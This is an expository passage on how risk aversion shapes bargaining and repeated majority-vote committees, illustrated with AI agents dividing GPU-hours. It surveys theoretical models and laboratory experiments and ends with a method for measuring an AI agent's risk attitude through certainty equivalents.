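Differences in curvature make these splits unequal. Two agents with the same utility function and the same fallback get 30 hours each, however risk-averse they are. If both principals use the same model with the same settings, even extreme caution shouldn't favor either of them. Making only one agent more cautious would move hours to the other, even if there is a good safety reason for the change.

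An agent with a worse fallback gets a smaller share even when both agents have equally curved utility functions. Suppose agent 1 falls back on 10 hours and agent 2 on nothing. Two risk-neutral agents would split the pool 35/25. If both have γ = 0.5, the split is 40/20, and if both have γ = 0.95, it is about 55/5. The gap widens because greater risk aversion makes ending up with nothing worse, and only agent 2 faces that outcome. Giving agent 2 a 10-hour fallback as well restores the 30/30 split in all three cases.

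## Predicting what a committee does when it votes again and again

Two agents can divide a resource only if both agree. A committee of three that decides by majority can leave one member out, and if it meets every period, a member that does well now may get nothing next time. The standard model is the procedure described earlier, in which a randomly chosen member proposes a division and the previous one stays in place if the proposal fails. Dennis Epple and Michael Riordan introduced it in 1987, David Baron and Tasos Kalandrakis developed it, and Battaglini and Palfrey added curved utility functions. The model fits any standing allocation, such as a compute quota that renews automatically every week.

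### How a member values a division

A member deciding how to vote has to consider both what a division pays now and how it will affect the next vote. The value of a division θ to a member is

u(θ) = U(θ) + δv(θ),

where U(θ) is the member's utility from this period's hours and v(θ) is the utility it expects from later periods if θ is the next status quo. The second term depends on what the other members will propose and accept. Their choices depend on their own expectations, so a solution has to cover all three members at once.

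Battaglini and Palfrey look for solutions in which members respond only to the current status quo and proposal, so they don't hold grudges or keep promises from earlier periods. Game theorists call such strategies Markov. Members in interchangeable positions also behave alike, and each member votes as though its own vote decided the outcome. An AI agent with no record of earlier periods meets the Markov condition automatically. Agents that remember past votes could reward and punish each other, which makes many more outcomes possible.

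### Risk-neutral members take turns with the whole pool

Baron showed in 1996 that a committee voting repeatedly on a point on a line, such as a tax rate, eventually settles on the median member's favorite. *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis, 2001) instead studies three risk-neutral members dividing a fixed amount, and finds an equilibrium in which each proposer eventually takes everything. This happens whatever the discount factor δ is and however the committee starts, and it takes at most 2.5 periods on average.

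If the committee starts at 20/20/20 and δ = 0.83, Kalandrakis's equations imply that the first proposer keeps 45.5 hours, gives one partner 14.5 and leaves the other member with nothing. The partner votes for this even though it already has 20 hours, because with a smaller share its vote will take fewer hours to win in the next round. If the excluded member proposes next, it will seek the vote of the partner with 14.5 hours rather than the member with 45.5, and the partner will get 14.5 hours again. That prospect is worth 5.5 hours to the partner today, which makes up for the 5.5 it gives up.

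In the next period, either of the two members with hours can take the whole pool with the vote of the member that has none. That member agrees to get nothing again because the change makes later votes easier to win. Once one member holds all 60 hours, the other two have nothing to lose, so any later proposer can win a vote without offering hours in return. If the bargaining continues, the member that agreed to get nothing can expect 117.6 hours in total after voting yes and 112.4 after voting no.

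One-winner divisions are delayed only when the excluded member proposes, because it then has to share with a partner. This happens a third of the time. Once these divisions begin, they continue forever, and the winner changes in two periods out of three. Kalandrakis notes that the long-run pattern is the same as if the members ignored the future completely.

### What rotation costs a cautious member

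Risk-neutral members have no reason to avoid this rotation, since each of them averages 20 hours. Suppose instead that k of the three members share the pool equally in each period, and that each member is equally likely to be among them. A member with CRRA utility and γ below 1 then gets 60/k hours with probability k/3, which it values as much as a steady

(60/k) × (k/3)^(1/(1−γ)) hours.

At γ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so rotating the whole pool is worth 60 × 1/9, or 6.7 hours, and rotating two-member coalitions is worth 30 × 4/9, or 13.3 hours.

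| Arrangement | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating 60/0/0 | 20 hours | 6.7 hours | less than a millisecond |
| Rotating 30/30/0 | 20 hours | 13.3 hours | about half a minute |
| 20/20/20 in every period | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |

The proposer's choice is harder because it knows that it will get the next 60 hours. It can take everything now, after which the rotation continues, or propose an equal division that will last. At δ = 0.83, taking everything is worth a steady 26.8 hours to a risk-neutral proposer, more than the 20 it would get from equal division. It is worth only 12.0 to a proposer with γ = 0.5, because the extra 40 hours now add less utility than it later loses in periods with nothing. This proposer prefers a lasting equal division whenever δ is above 0.63, while a risk-neutral one never does.

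The comparison assumes that the equal division will last, which depends on the other members. If they have the same utility function, they face the same choice when their turn to propose comes. But a later proposer could pick a partner and move to 30/30/0, so the argument for sharing is incomplete until it covers every possible proposal and vote.

### The equilibrium with strongly curved utility

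Battaglini and Palfrey had no exact solution for curved utility functions, so they solved the model numerically. They allowed only shares in multiples of 5 units, which leaves 91 possible divisions. They began with members who propose and vote at random, where the solution is obvious. They then made the members slightly more likely to choose the better option, recomputed the solution, and repeated this until the members made almost no mistakes.

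The table shows what happens from one period to the next at δ = 0.83 for risk-neutral members and for members with γ = 0.95. The percentages are rounded.

| Division now | Next period, γ = 0 | Next period, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One-winner | One-winner 100% | Majoritarian 81%, equal 19% |
| Majoritarian | One-winner over 90%, same pair 8% | Same pair 77%, another pair 2%, equal 19%, one-winner 2% |
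| Equal or nearly equal | Majoritarian over 90%, equal 3% | Equal 98%, majoritarian most of the rest |

The risk-neutral committee again moves to one-winner divisions, although the winner gets 50 to 60 units rather than always 60. In this version an indifferent member votes yes only half the time, and the smallest bribe is 5 units, so the proposer often has to give up some units to secure a reliable vote. The committee with γ = 0.95 moves away from one-winner divisions. In the long run, more than 96% of the time, each member's share is between 20 and 40 units, which never happens in the risk-neutral committee.

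However, bargaining may end before a committee reaches its long-run outcome. At δ = 0.83 a committee lasts about six periods on average. The percentages in the table imply that a committee with γ = 0.95 needs about five periods to get from 30/30/0 to a nearly equal division, so it has only about a 58% chance of getting there in time. If it starts with an equal division, it has an 89% chance of keeping it throughout. The initial status quo therefore matters to anyone who wants equal shares of a short-lived resource, even if all the agents are very cautious.

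A γ of 0.95 is also extreme, chosen to contrast with risk neutrality. At lower values, a proposer facing an equal status quo may prefer to keep it or to form a two-member coalition. Battaglini and Palfrey point out that an equal share is attractive only if utility is curved enough and the bargaining is likely enough to continue. With a very low δ, even a cautious proposer prefers nearly 60 hours to 30, and 30 to 20.

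### When the committee can choose only certain divisions

An operator may offer only a few divisions, for instance because the machines come in large blocks. Battaglini and Palfrey analyze two such menus, one of which contains 20/20/20 and the three ways of giving two members 30 each. If the members are risk-neutral, the only equilibrium of the kind Battaglini and Palfrey study is a rotation of two-member coalitions. This rotation remains an equilibrium for every increasing utility function, however curved, but they don't prove that it is still the only one.

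The proof sets a member's utility at 0 for no hours, 1 for 30 hours and a for 20 hours, where a is between 0 and 1. More curvature means a higher a. Suppose each member always proposes one of the two pairs that include it, picked at random, votes for whichever option gives it more hours now, and tosses a coin if both give it the same. A member of the current pair then has a 5/6 chance of being in the next period's pair, compared with 2/3 for a member under an equal division and 1/3 for a member left out of the current pair.

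Let D be how much more a member values being in the pair than being excluded. Being in the pair gives a member 1 more now and raises the chance of being in the next pair by a half, so D = 1 + δD/2, which gives D = 2/(2−δ). A member prefers being in the pair to an equal division by (1−a) + δD/6, and prefers an equal division to exclusion by a + δD/3. Both differences are positive for every a between 0 and 1, so short-sighted voting is also the best long-run policy. A proposal of 20/20/20 therefore always fails, because both members of the current pair vote against it.

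The next table converts these values into steady hours at δ = 0.83.

| Position | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In the current pair | 22.9 | 17.5 |
| Equal division now, rotation afterwards | 20 | 14.4 |
| Excluded now | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| Equal division forever | 20 | 20 |

With γ = 0.5, even the two members with 30 hours would be better off with a permanent equal division. They can't get one because the next proposer would break it and easily find a partner. On this menu, an equal division also gives less protection than a place in the pair, since the chance of getting nothing in the next period is 1/3 under the equal division and only 1/6 in the pair. A place in the pair is more dangerous with the full range of divisions, because a later proposer can win the excluded member's vote with a small share and take nearly everything. On this menu, the proposer has to give 30 hours for any vote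 that breaks up a pair.

The other menu replaces the 30/30/0 splits with 30/15/15 and its two rearrangements. An equal division beats each alternative by two votes to one, because both members on 15 gain from it. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. A committee that starts with an equal division keeps it forever. But risk-neutral members who start at 30/15/15 never adopt equal division, even though any proposer could get it passed.

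Suppose a member with 15 hours has the right to propose. It can secure 20 hours in every period by proposing an equal split. If it asks for 30 instead, the member that now has 30 votes no, and the other member, which gets 15 either way, votes yes or no at random. The proposal passes half the time, and even counting the failures, a risk-neutral member expects the equivalent of 20.7 hours per period at δ = 0.83. All three members reason this way, so the 30-hour share moves from member to member.

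Battaglini and Palfrey prove this result only for risk-neutral members, and here the curvature of members' utility can change it. At δ = 0.83, the rotation remains an equilibrium up to a γ of about 0.6. Above that, a member receiving 15 would rather take a certain 20 from an equal division than gamble on getting 30. Offering a moderate alternative to equality can therefore help cautious agents reach an equal division. On the menu with 30/30/0, they would need some other rule to protect equal division.

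### Compromise without risk aversion, and risk aversion without compromise

When the committee can choose any division, the model has several equilibria for the same γ and δ. Battaglini and Palfrey say they can't rule out equilibria beyond those they computed. Later authors constructed some in which risk aversion seems much less decisive.

*On dynamic compromise* (Bowen and Zahran, 2012) describes an equilibrium in which more than a bare majority of members can keep a share. It requires members who are neither too impatient nor too patient and an initial division that is not too unequal. The compromise holds only because members fear that an unequal division could leave the committee with no compromise at all. The range of discount factors δ that supports the equilibrium widens as the committee grows, so larger committees can compromise more easily in this sense.

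Anesi and Seidmann (2015), in *Bargaining in Standing Committees with an Endogenous Default*, point out that Bowen and Zahran need strictly concave utility, and show that patient members can reach a lasting compromise without risk aversion. In their three-member example, converted to a pool of 60 hours, member 1 always proposes 20/20/10, member 2 proposes 10/20/20 and member 3 proposes 20/10/20. Whichever proposal is made first passes and stays in force forever, although it leaves 10 hours unused in every period.

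A member who gets 20 hours refuses every change, even one that would give that member all 60 hours. If the member accepted, the next proposer would fix one of the three divisions for good, leaving the member with a two-thirds chance of 20 hours and a one-third chance of 10, an average of 16.7. At δ = 12/13 (about 0.92), a risk-neutral member values 60 hours now and an average of 16.7 from then on the same as a steady 20. At any higher δ, that member is better off refusing.

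The same reasoning applies to divisions that waste no hours. If two members get g hours each and the third gets the rest, risk-neutral members can sustain the division as long as g is at least 60 − 40δ and more than 20. This allows 27/27/6 at δ = 0.83 and 24/24/12 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.83, the same risk-neutral members could therefore end up with either one-winner rotation or a permanent 27/27/6, depending on what they expect of each other.

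Full equality is also possible. Richter's *Fully Absorbing Dynamic Compromise* (2014) constructs an equilibrium in which sufficiently patient members reach an equal division from any starting point and keep it. This works if members can propose leaving part of the pool unused. They make such proposals only to punish departures from equality, so no waste occurs in equilibrium. A rule that every hour must go to someone would remove this threat. But Anesi and Seidmann show that without such a rule, patient members can also get stuck wasting almost the whole pool under any voting threshold short of unanimity.

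Risk aversion does not guarantee compromise either. Anesi and Seidmann report that Kalandrakis later extended the one-winner result to committees of five or more members with concave utility, again for any shared δ. A risk-averse agent may thus end up in a rotation it dislikes because each proposer expects the next one to take everything. Risk aversion makes stable sharing more valuable, but members still need to expect the others to maintain it. For a designer, an equal starting division and a clear convention about keeping it may matter as much as the agents' γ.

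### When members differ in risk aversion

These models of repeated voting give little indication of whether a cautious member does better or worse than a bold one. Anesi and Seidmann let each member have its own concave utility function, but if members are patient enough, any division that gives hours to at least two of the three can last, so the model doesn't predict who gets more. The most relevant theory for committees that mix cautious and bold members is about one-time bargaining, which ends once a proposal passes. Harrington (1990), in *The Role of Risk Preferences in Bargaining*, extends the alternating-offers model to any number of agents. In that model, risk aversion lowers the smallest share an agent will vote for, as it does with two agents, and changes how likely the agent is to be in the winning coalition. Harrington concludes that being relatively risk-averse is an advantage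 as long as the agents' preferences are not too diverse.

For example, suppose three members divide 60 hours once, by majority vote, with a randomly chosen proposer in each round. After each failed proposal, there is a 10% chance that the talks end and everyone gets nothing. Two members are risk-neutral, and the third member's γ varies across the table. Each proposer wins a majority by offering hours to whichever of the other two would accept fewer, choosing at random if both would accept the same number.

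| γ of the third member | Price of its vote, in hours | How often the others include it | Its average hours | Average hours of each risk-neutral member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 16.3 | 85% | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 100% | 13.0 | 23.5 |

At γ = 0.5, the cautious member demands the same share for its vote as the risk-neutral members do. If it demanded less, the others would always include it in their coalition, and that guaranteed place would lead it to demand more. Its demand and its chance of inclusion therefore adjust until all three members demand the same share. The cautious member gets nothing only about 10% of the time, compared with 45% for each risk-neutral member.

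The advantage is greatest at a γ of about 0.72, where the others always include the cautious member and it averages 25.2 hours. With more curvature, it can't be included any more often and it accepts fewer hours for its vote. Above a γ of about 0.81, it averages fewer than 20 hours. A higher risk of breakdown also lowers its average. If the talks have a 50% chance of ending after each refusal, a member with γ = 0.5 is always included but accepts only 3.1 hours for its vote, and its average falls to 18.6 hours.

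How caution affects an agent's share depends heavily on the voting threshold. Under unanimity, every member must be in the coalition, so a cautious agent accepts fewer hours without being included more often. As the chance of breakdown approaches zero, the member with γ = 0.5 averages 23.1 hours under majority rule but gets 12 under unanimity. Changing from unanimity to majority rule could therefore turn a cautious agent's disadvantage into an advantage, although its hours would become less predictable.

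*The Condorcet Paradox Revisited* reports a similar pattern for three players choosing among fixed alternatives. In that setting, when a player comes to like its middle alternative more relative to a gamble between its best and worst, its bargaining position never gets worse and may improve.

These results may not apply directly to a committee that votes every period. An agent willing to accept a small share joins more coalitions, but when the status quo carries over between votes, a small share now can also make that agent easier to exploit later. The advantage disappears when the menu is restricted to 30/30/0 splits. The proof for that menu compares each member's positions using only that member's own utility, so the rotation remains an equilibrium even if the members have different γs. Every coalition partner gets 30 hours, so a cautious member can't win extra invitations by accepting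 less, and it is in the pair two-thirds of the time like everyone else.

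## What human bargainers did

Bargaining theory makes clear predictions about cautious agents, and economists have tested some of these predictions on students playing for money. Battaglini and Palfrey ran their committee procedure in a laboratory at Princeton. Others have studied pairs of people bargaining over cash or lottery tickets. The committees shared much more than theory predicts for risk-neutral members. Risk aversion plausibly explains some of the sharing, but it's hard to tell how much.

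### The committee experiment

The experiment had 57 students across five sessions. They followed the procedure described earlier, except that all three committee members typed a proposal before the computer picked one at random. A die roll determined whether the match continued. Each match started from a randomly drawn status quo, and students changed committees after every match. At the end they received their total earnings from all rounds in cash, which averaged about $30, including $10 for showing up, so the pool in a single round was worth only about a dollar.

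Two sessions, with 21 students and δ = 0.75, used the restricted menus. Each session played ten matches on the menu with 30/30/0 splits and ten on the menu with 30/15/15 splits, and the second session reversed the order of the first. In the other three sessions, 36 students played ten matches in which they could propose any division into whole numbers. Of these students, 24 played with δ = 0.75 and 12 with δ = 0.83. Battaglini and Palfrey call committees with δ = 0.75 impatient and those with δ = 0.83 patient.

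### What the committees chose

Equal division won 24 of 291 rounds (8%) on the menu with 30/30/0 splits and 136 of 215 (63%) on the menu with 30/15/15 splits. The equilibrium predicts a difference in this direction, because moving to equality benefits two of the three members on the second menu but only one on the first.

The committees didn't always behave as the theory predicts, though. On the first menu, they should have voted out an equal status quo immediately, but they kept it in 19 of 37 votes. On the second menu, risk-neutral members should never move from 30/15/15 to an equal division, but the committees did so in 31 of 103 rounds.

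Moderate curvature doesn't explain those 31 moves. If the other members keep asking for 30, then at δ = 0.75 a member with 15 units and γ = 0.5 still does slightly better by asking for 30 too. To that member, asking for 30 is worth as much as a steady 20.4 units, while an equal division is worth 20. The two options are so close that ordinary mistakes are enough to explain why 37% of these members' proposals were for equality. Battaglini and Palfrey also added curvature to their model of the restricted menus, and its predictions barely changed. The evidence for curvature therefore comes from the 36 students who could propose any division.

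| Division in force after the vote | Patient committees, δ = 0.83 | Impatient committees, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| One-winner | 12% | 26% |
| Majoritarian | 45% | 64% |
| Equal or nearly equal | 43% | 10% |

These percentages were calculated from the counts in the published table. The article's text gives the first figure as 10% in one place and 12% in another. Risk-neutral members should have ended up with one-winner divisions at either value of δ, so the standard prediction failed.

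Patient committees divided equally more often, mainly because they kept equal divisions once they had them. When the status quo was equal, patient committees kept it in 88% of rounds and impatient ones in 42%. Both rarely switched to an equal division from another one (16 of 164 rounds for patient committees and 12 of 287 for impatient ones).

According to the tables in Battaglini and Palfrey's 2007 working paper, patient committees passed only 14 of 35 proposals to replace an equal division with a two-member coalition, while impatient committees passed 31 of 45. The member invited into the coalition would usually have earned more in that round by voting yes, but in the patient session most of these members seem to have voted no.

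Students also tended to keep the same partner. On the menu with 30/30/0 splits, when members of the current pair proposed a pair again, they chose the same partner 76% of the time. In equilibrium, they would choose at random and keep the same partner only half the time. Keeping a partner is safer if the partner returns the favor, but the equilibrium assumes that members treat the other two alike, which rules out such loyalty.

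### Estimating curvature from imperfect choices

People make mistakes, so Battaglini and Palfrey estimated γ together with λ, which measures how reliably members choose the best option. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's expected utility, counting future periods. Members choose at random when λ = 0 and almost always choose the best option when λ is large.

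The estimation repeats four steps.

1. Pick a value of γ and a value of λ.
2. Work out how members would propose and vote if each of them made mistakes at this rate and expected the others to do the same. This uses the simplified grid of 91 divisions.
3. Calculate how probable the students' actual proposals and votes would be under that behavior.
4. Repeat with other values, and keep the pair that makes the actual choices most probable.

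| Data | γ | λ | Units as good as an even chance of 60 or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient committees | 0.70 | 8.01 | 6 |
| Impatient committees | 0.40 | 1.20 | 19 |
| Both together | 0.50 | 1.68 | 15 |

Under the pooled estimates, a member who ignored the future and whose vote decided between 30 units and 20 would choose 30 about 97% of the time.

The two parameters are hard to estimate separately. With this utility function, a higher γ shrinks the difference in utility between 20 units and 30, so λ has to rise to produce equally reliable choices. For patient committees, lowering γ from 0.70 to 0.65 reduces the best-fitting λ from 8.01 to 3.01, and the fit hardly worsens. The large gap between the two λs in the table therefore doesn't mean that patient students were nearly seven times as careful.

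A statistical test rejects γ = 0 in both treatments (p < 0.001), but it probably overstates the certainty of the result. The 12 students in the patient session made 858 proposals, and choices by the same few people aren't independent evidence.

The difference between 0.70 and 0.40 is also hard to explain. Curvature is supposed to be a trait of the person, so a different die shouldn't change it, and the students all came from the same university. With so few students, the difference could be chance, or the estimates of γ may reflect some other reason why patient committees shared more.

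The fitted model predicts some outcomes in patient committees well and others badly. It predicts that a majoritarian status quo is followed by another majoritarian division 79% of the time, which matches the actual rate. For equal divisions it predicts 96%, and the actual rate was 88%. But it predicts that a one-winner division is followed by another only 3% of the time, and this happened in 19 of 34 cases. Battaglini and Palfrey point out that these cases are few. Still, students with γ = 0.7 should be eager to leave one-winner divisions, and these committees often stayed in them.

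### Curvature or a taste for fairness?

Battaglini and Palfrey think the students were selfish and had curved utility functions. Their main evidence against a taste for fairness is the voting on the restricted menus, where 715 of 749 votes (95%) went to the option that gave the voter more in that round. When students chose between 30 units in a 30/30/0 split and 20 in an equal division, they voted for the 30 in 68 of 80 cases. (The working paper's text gives 56 of 65, but its table agrees with the published count.) Proposers also used their advantages, and in patient committees, members who already had nearly everything proposed to keep it 88% of the time.

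Many of the 749 votes don't test fairness, because the selfish choice was often also the more equal one. The counts in the working paper allow a finer comparison.

| The voter's choice | Votes for the smaller share |
|---|---|
| 30 units, or 20 in an equal division | 19 of 183 (10%) |
| 20 in an equal division, or 15 | 11 of 206 (5%) |
| 20 in an equal division, or nothing | 0 of 40 |
| 30 units, or 15 or nothing, with no equal division on offer | 4 of 320 (1%) |

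A few students probably did care about equality. Students gave up 10 units for an equal division about twice as often as they gave up 5 units to avoid one, whereas votes for the smaller share should become rarer as the loss grows if they are all mistakes. But one or two people could account for most of the 19 votes. The other 90% of votes in the first row went to the larger share, so a strong taste for equality can't have been common.

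These votes are good evidence of selfishness but not of curvature, because any selfish member offered these menus prefers 30 units to 20, with or without curvature. The estimates of γ come from different students, who could propose any division and who voted less short-sightedly. In the patient session, 83% of votes went to the larger immediate payoff. Battaglini and Palfrey didn't fit a model with a taste for equality to these sessions, so they didn't test whether it would explain the results better than curvature does.

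They also inferred γ from the same play it is meant to explain, without measuring the students' risk attitudes separately, and they varied δ but not curvature. The effect of δ rules out the explanation that members were selfish, had linear utility and played the predicted equilibrium. But the effect could come from curvature or from a concern for fairness, because a member who values equality for its own sake also has more reason to protect an equal division when it is likely to last.

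Even the effect of patience is uncertain, because only one session had δ = 0.83. The 12 students in that session kept meeting each other in new committees, so a habit of sharing that started in one committee could have spread to the rest. Another group with the same δ might have developed a different habit.

The way the students were paid creates a further problem. They took home their total across all rounds, but the model adds up utility round by round, so a round with nothing hurts a member with γ = 0.5 even if the next round brings 60 units. Suppose a student with γ = 0.5 over the total plays 60 rounds and has a one-in-three chance of getting the whole pool each time. Compared with a steady 20 units per round, the risk lowers the value of the total by less than 1%. In the model, where each round counts separately, the same risk lowers the value by 67%.

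Battaglini and Palfrey's explanation therefore works only if students treated each round's earnings as money they had to spend immediately. They may well have done so, but they may also have disliked being left out or found an equal division easier to defend. The round-by-round model fits agents that need GPU-hours better than it fits students who collect cash, because nobody can save unused hours for later.

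The case for curvature is supported by the fact that the estimates fall within the range of 0.40 to 0.70 that other researchers have found in auctions, laboratory games and choices between lotteries. A γ of about 0.5 therefore describes reasonably well how people behave in small-stakes experiments, but it explains less well why these particular committees shared.

### Sharing because the game is hard

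Palfrey later worked on another explanation, that people share because they can't tell who is in a weak position. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) had groups of three divide a single prize by majority vote. Each game ended when a proposal passed or when it reached its limit of one, two or three rounds.

One of their examples shows how quickly such games become confusing. Alice, Bob and Carol make proposals in that order, which they all know. Suppose they are dividing 60 GPU-hours, and that if all three proposals fail, Alice gets 10 hours, Bob 20 and Carol 30. Alice can take all 60 hours with Carol's vote, even though Carol seems to be in the strongest position.

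Working backward shows why. In the third round Carol would need one vote, and Alice would accept fewer hours for hers than Bob would, so Carol would give Alice 10 hours and keep 50. Bob knows this, so in the second round he would also give Alice 10 hours for her vote and leave Carol with nothing. Carol therefore expects nothing if Alice's first proposal fails, and has no reason to vote against it.

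Most people wouldn't see this. Even if Alice did, she might worry that Carol didn't and would vote no.

Agranov and colleagues ran their games at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California, Irvine. At Caltech, 86% of proposals in one-round games shared the prize with just one partner. In those proposals, the proposer kept 77% of the prize on average, and only 9% were equal splits. In three-round games, proposers who picked the theoretically weak partner kept just over half, and 62% of these proposals were equal splits. At Irvine, where students have lower average mathematics scores, the shift toward equal splits came earlier and went further. In some three-round games there, 90% of the offers to weak partners were equal splits.

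Student voters at both universities also behaved differently in longer games, paying no noticeable attention to how unequal a proposal was in one-round games but taking it into account in three-round games. Given how people voted, a selfish proposer could do little better than offer a partner an equal share.

A fixed taste for fairness doesn't explain why equality increases with the number of rounds. Agranov and colleagues offer a simple model of a risk-neutral proposer who has no idea what a partner will accept. If every minimum demand from zero up to some limit of at least half the prize seems equally likely, the chance that an offer passes is proportional to its size x, measured as a fraction of the prize. The proposer keeps 1 − x if it passes and expects some fraction d if it fails. The best offer maximizes x(1 − x − d), which gives

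x = (1 − d)/2.

A proposer who expects to get nothing if the proposal fails offers half, which splits a 60-hour pool 30/30/0. A proposer who expects to get 12 hours if it fails offers 24 and keeps 36. An even split between two partners can therefore come from uncertainty alone, without risk aversion or concern for the partner.

This could explain much of what the committees at Princeton did. They had 1,891 possible divisions and no fixed end, so working out the equilibrium was far harder than in a three-round game. Proposers who couldn't tell how little a partner would accept may have offered half to be safe. That would produce many 30/30/0 divisions and few with a single winner, as happened in the impatient committees.

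Complexity is a less convincing explanation for three-way equality. Most of the equal splits in the newer experiment were between two partners, with the third member getting nothing. Complexity also doesn't easily explain the effect of patience, because patient and impatient committees had the same rules and the same possible divisions. And at δ = 0.75, three-way equality was about as common when committees had four options, including 30/30/0 splits (8%), as when they could choose freely among 1,891 (10%).

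Complexity may also add to the effect of risk aversion, because a proposer in a harder game knows less about which offers will be accepted, and a risk-averse proposer will offer more to avoid a rejection. If people share because they are risk-averse, an AI agent with the same γ should share too. But if they share because they can't work out the game, an agent that reasons better may see that Carol is weak and take the whole pool.

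### Bargaining over lottery tickets

In two-person experiments, researchers have controlled risk attitudes more directly. *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes a method in which two people bargain over lottery tickets instead of money. Each player has a large prize and a small one, and the player's share of the tickets is the probability of winning the large one. If the two don't agree, each gets the small prize.

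Risk attitudes matter only when there are at least three possible outcomes, as in a choice between $10 for certain and a gamble between $20 and nothing. With only two possible prizes, every player wants the highest chance of the better one. If the large prize has a utility of 1 and the small prize 0, holding 70% of the lottery tickets has a utility of 0.7, however cautious the player is. The Nash solution therefore gives each player half the tickets, even if one player's prize is worth much more than the other's.

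The same method could help answer the question the committee experiment left open. In every round, an experimenter could convert x units into a √(x/60) chance of winning the prize. Then 15 units would give a 50% chance, and any student who maximizes expected utility would behave as if γ were 0.5. The experimenter could give other students a straight-line conversion, which would vary curvature without changing anything else about the committee.

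When players knew only their own prizes, or knew that the prizes were equal, they agreed to split the tickets almost 50/50. But their agreements changed when they knew that the prizes were unequal. In a 1982 experiment by Roth and Keith Murnighan, one player could win $20 and the other $5. If the $5 player knew both prizes, agreements clustered around two points. One was an equal split of the tickets. The other gave 20% of them to the $20 player and 80% to the $5 player, so that each player's expected winnings were $4. Economists call such obvious candidates for agreement focal points.

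The theory doesn't predict this, because knowing the other player's prize doesn't change anyone's utility. Having more information doesn't fully explain it either, since knowing the other player's prize no longer had the same effect when the experimenters expressed the prizes in an artificial commodity instead of money. Roth suggests that players share a sense of which demands are credible, and that a demand for equal money is credible but a demand for equal amounts of an artificial commodity isn't.

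The focal points also led to failed negotiations. Disagreement was most common, at 33%, when only the $5 player knew both prizes but didn't know that the $20 player lacked this information. The $5 player then couldn't tell whether the $20 player's doubts about the $5 prize were sincere or a bargaining ploy.

### Does caution cost a bargainer anything?

To test the effect of risk aversion itself, Murnighan and colleagues had to let it influence the bargaining again. According to Roth, they measured the players' risk attitudes directly and then studied how differences in those attitudes affected the bargaining. Their three experiments covered both the usual prediction and the exception for agreements that may turn out worse than no deal.

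To see how the exception works with lottery tickets, suppose two agents bargain over tickets for a prize of 60 GPU-hours. Each gets 15 GPU-hours for certain if they fail to agree, but if they agree, the one who loses the draw gets nothing. A risk-neutral agent needs at least 25% of the tickets to make an agreement worthwhile, and a cautious agent with γ = 0.5 needs at least 50%. The Nash solution then gives the cautious agent 62.5% of the tickets. If both agents got nothing without an agreement, each would receive half the tickets.

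The results only modestly supported both predictions. For the amounts of money involved, risk aversion seemed to matter less than the focal points in the earlier experiments.

Risk aversion should have only a small effect if people's caution depends on what is at stake relative to everything they own. When a CARA bargainer with α = 0.01 per dollar divides $20 with a risk-neutral opponent, the Nash solution gives the cautious player about $9.75, only 25 cents less than an even split. If the same player instead had a γ of 0.5 over the $20 alone, the predicted share would be $6.67, a difference researchers could hardly miss. The modest results are therefore hard to reconcile with the γ of 0.5 from the committee experiment, unless the players in each pair had very similar risk attitudes.

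So the theory of two-agent splits may get the direction of the effect right and still predict little of what happens when the stakes are small. The division that seems obvious to the parties can easily matter more than their risk attitudes. This could change with larger stakes, but these experiments didn't test that.

Risk in the agreement itself can also change how people bargain, in ways the theory doesn't capture. *Bargaining with a residual claimant* reports an experiment in which one player received a fixed payment and the other took whatever was left of an uncertain total. As the standard model predicts, the player who bore the risk got extra compensation for it, sometimes enough to be better off than with a certain total.

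But the model also predicts that the more cautious risk-bearers should gain the most. In fact, when the total was uncertain, the risk-bearers' opponents bargained weakly, and the less cautious risk-bearers gained the most. The two sides also developed different ideas of what was fair, because only one bore the risk. This moved agreements in the risk-bearer's favor but made them harder to reach.

In *Fairness and risk in ultimatum bargaining*, Hyndman and Walker (2022) had one player make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and fairness and risk aversion were again mixed. Some pairs bargained over money and others over tickets for a prize that only one player in each pair could win. Proposers offered a smaller percentage of tickets than of money, while responders required a larger percentage of tickets before accepting.

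Hyndman and Walker think the responders were risk-averse and also cared about whether the final outcome was fair. For someone with γ = 0.5, a 30% chance of 60 hours is worth only 5.4 certain hours, while 30% of a divisible pool is worth 18, so a responder loses less by refusing an insulting offer of tickets. Even an equal split of the tickets leaves one player with everything and the other with nothing, so a responder who cares about the final outcome may want extra tickets to compensate. The proposers apparently didn't anticipate either reaction. People who would accept an equal share of a compute pool may therefore object to an equal chance of getting all of it, and the person proposing the draw may not expect the objection.

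## Measuring the risk attitude of an AI agent

Battaglini and Palfrey had to estimate risk attitude (γ) from the same committee play it was meant to explain. With an AI agent, an experimenter can measure the risk attitude first and then test whether it predicts how the agent bargains. The experimenter can cheaply ask the same question hundreds of times, starting a new session each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Researchers have tested dozens of language models, the systems behind most current AI agents, in this way. The newest models are mostly close to risk-neutral in simple gambles, but their answers can change with the size of the stakes, who benefits, and which good is being gambled.

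### Finding the switching point

The usual method, which economists first used with people, has five steps.

1. Fix a gamble in the resource at stake, such as an even chance of 60 GPU-hours or none.
2. Offer the agent a choice between this gamble and each of a series of sure amounts, from well below the gamble's average to well above it.
3. Repeat each choice many times in separate sessions, swapping which option comes first.
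4. Find the sure amount at which the agent picks each option half the time. This switching point is its certainty equivalent.
5. Do the same with other gambles, fit utility curves to some of the answers, and check how well the curves predict the rest.

Suppose the agent switches at 15 hours. Under CRRA, indifference means that 15^(1−γ) = ½ × 60^(1−γ). Dividing both sides by 60^(1−γ) gives (1/4)^(1−γ) = 1/2, so 1−γ is 1/2 and γ = 0.5. For any switching point c below 60, the same steps give

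γ = 1 − ln 2 / ln(60/c).

A switching point of 14 hours would give 0.52 and one of 16 would give 0.48, so small errors matter little here.

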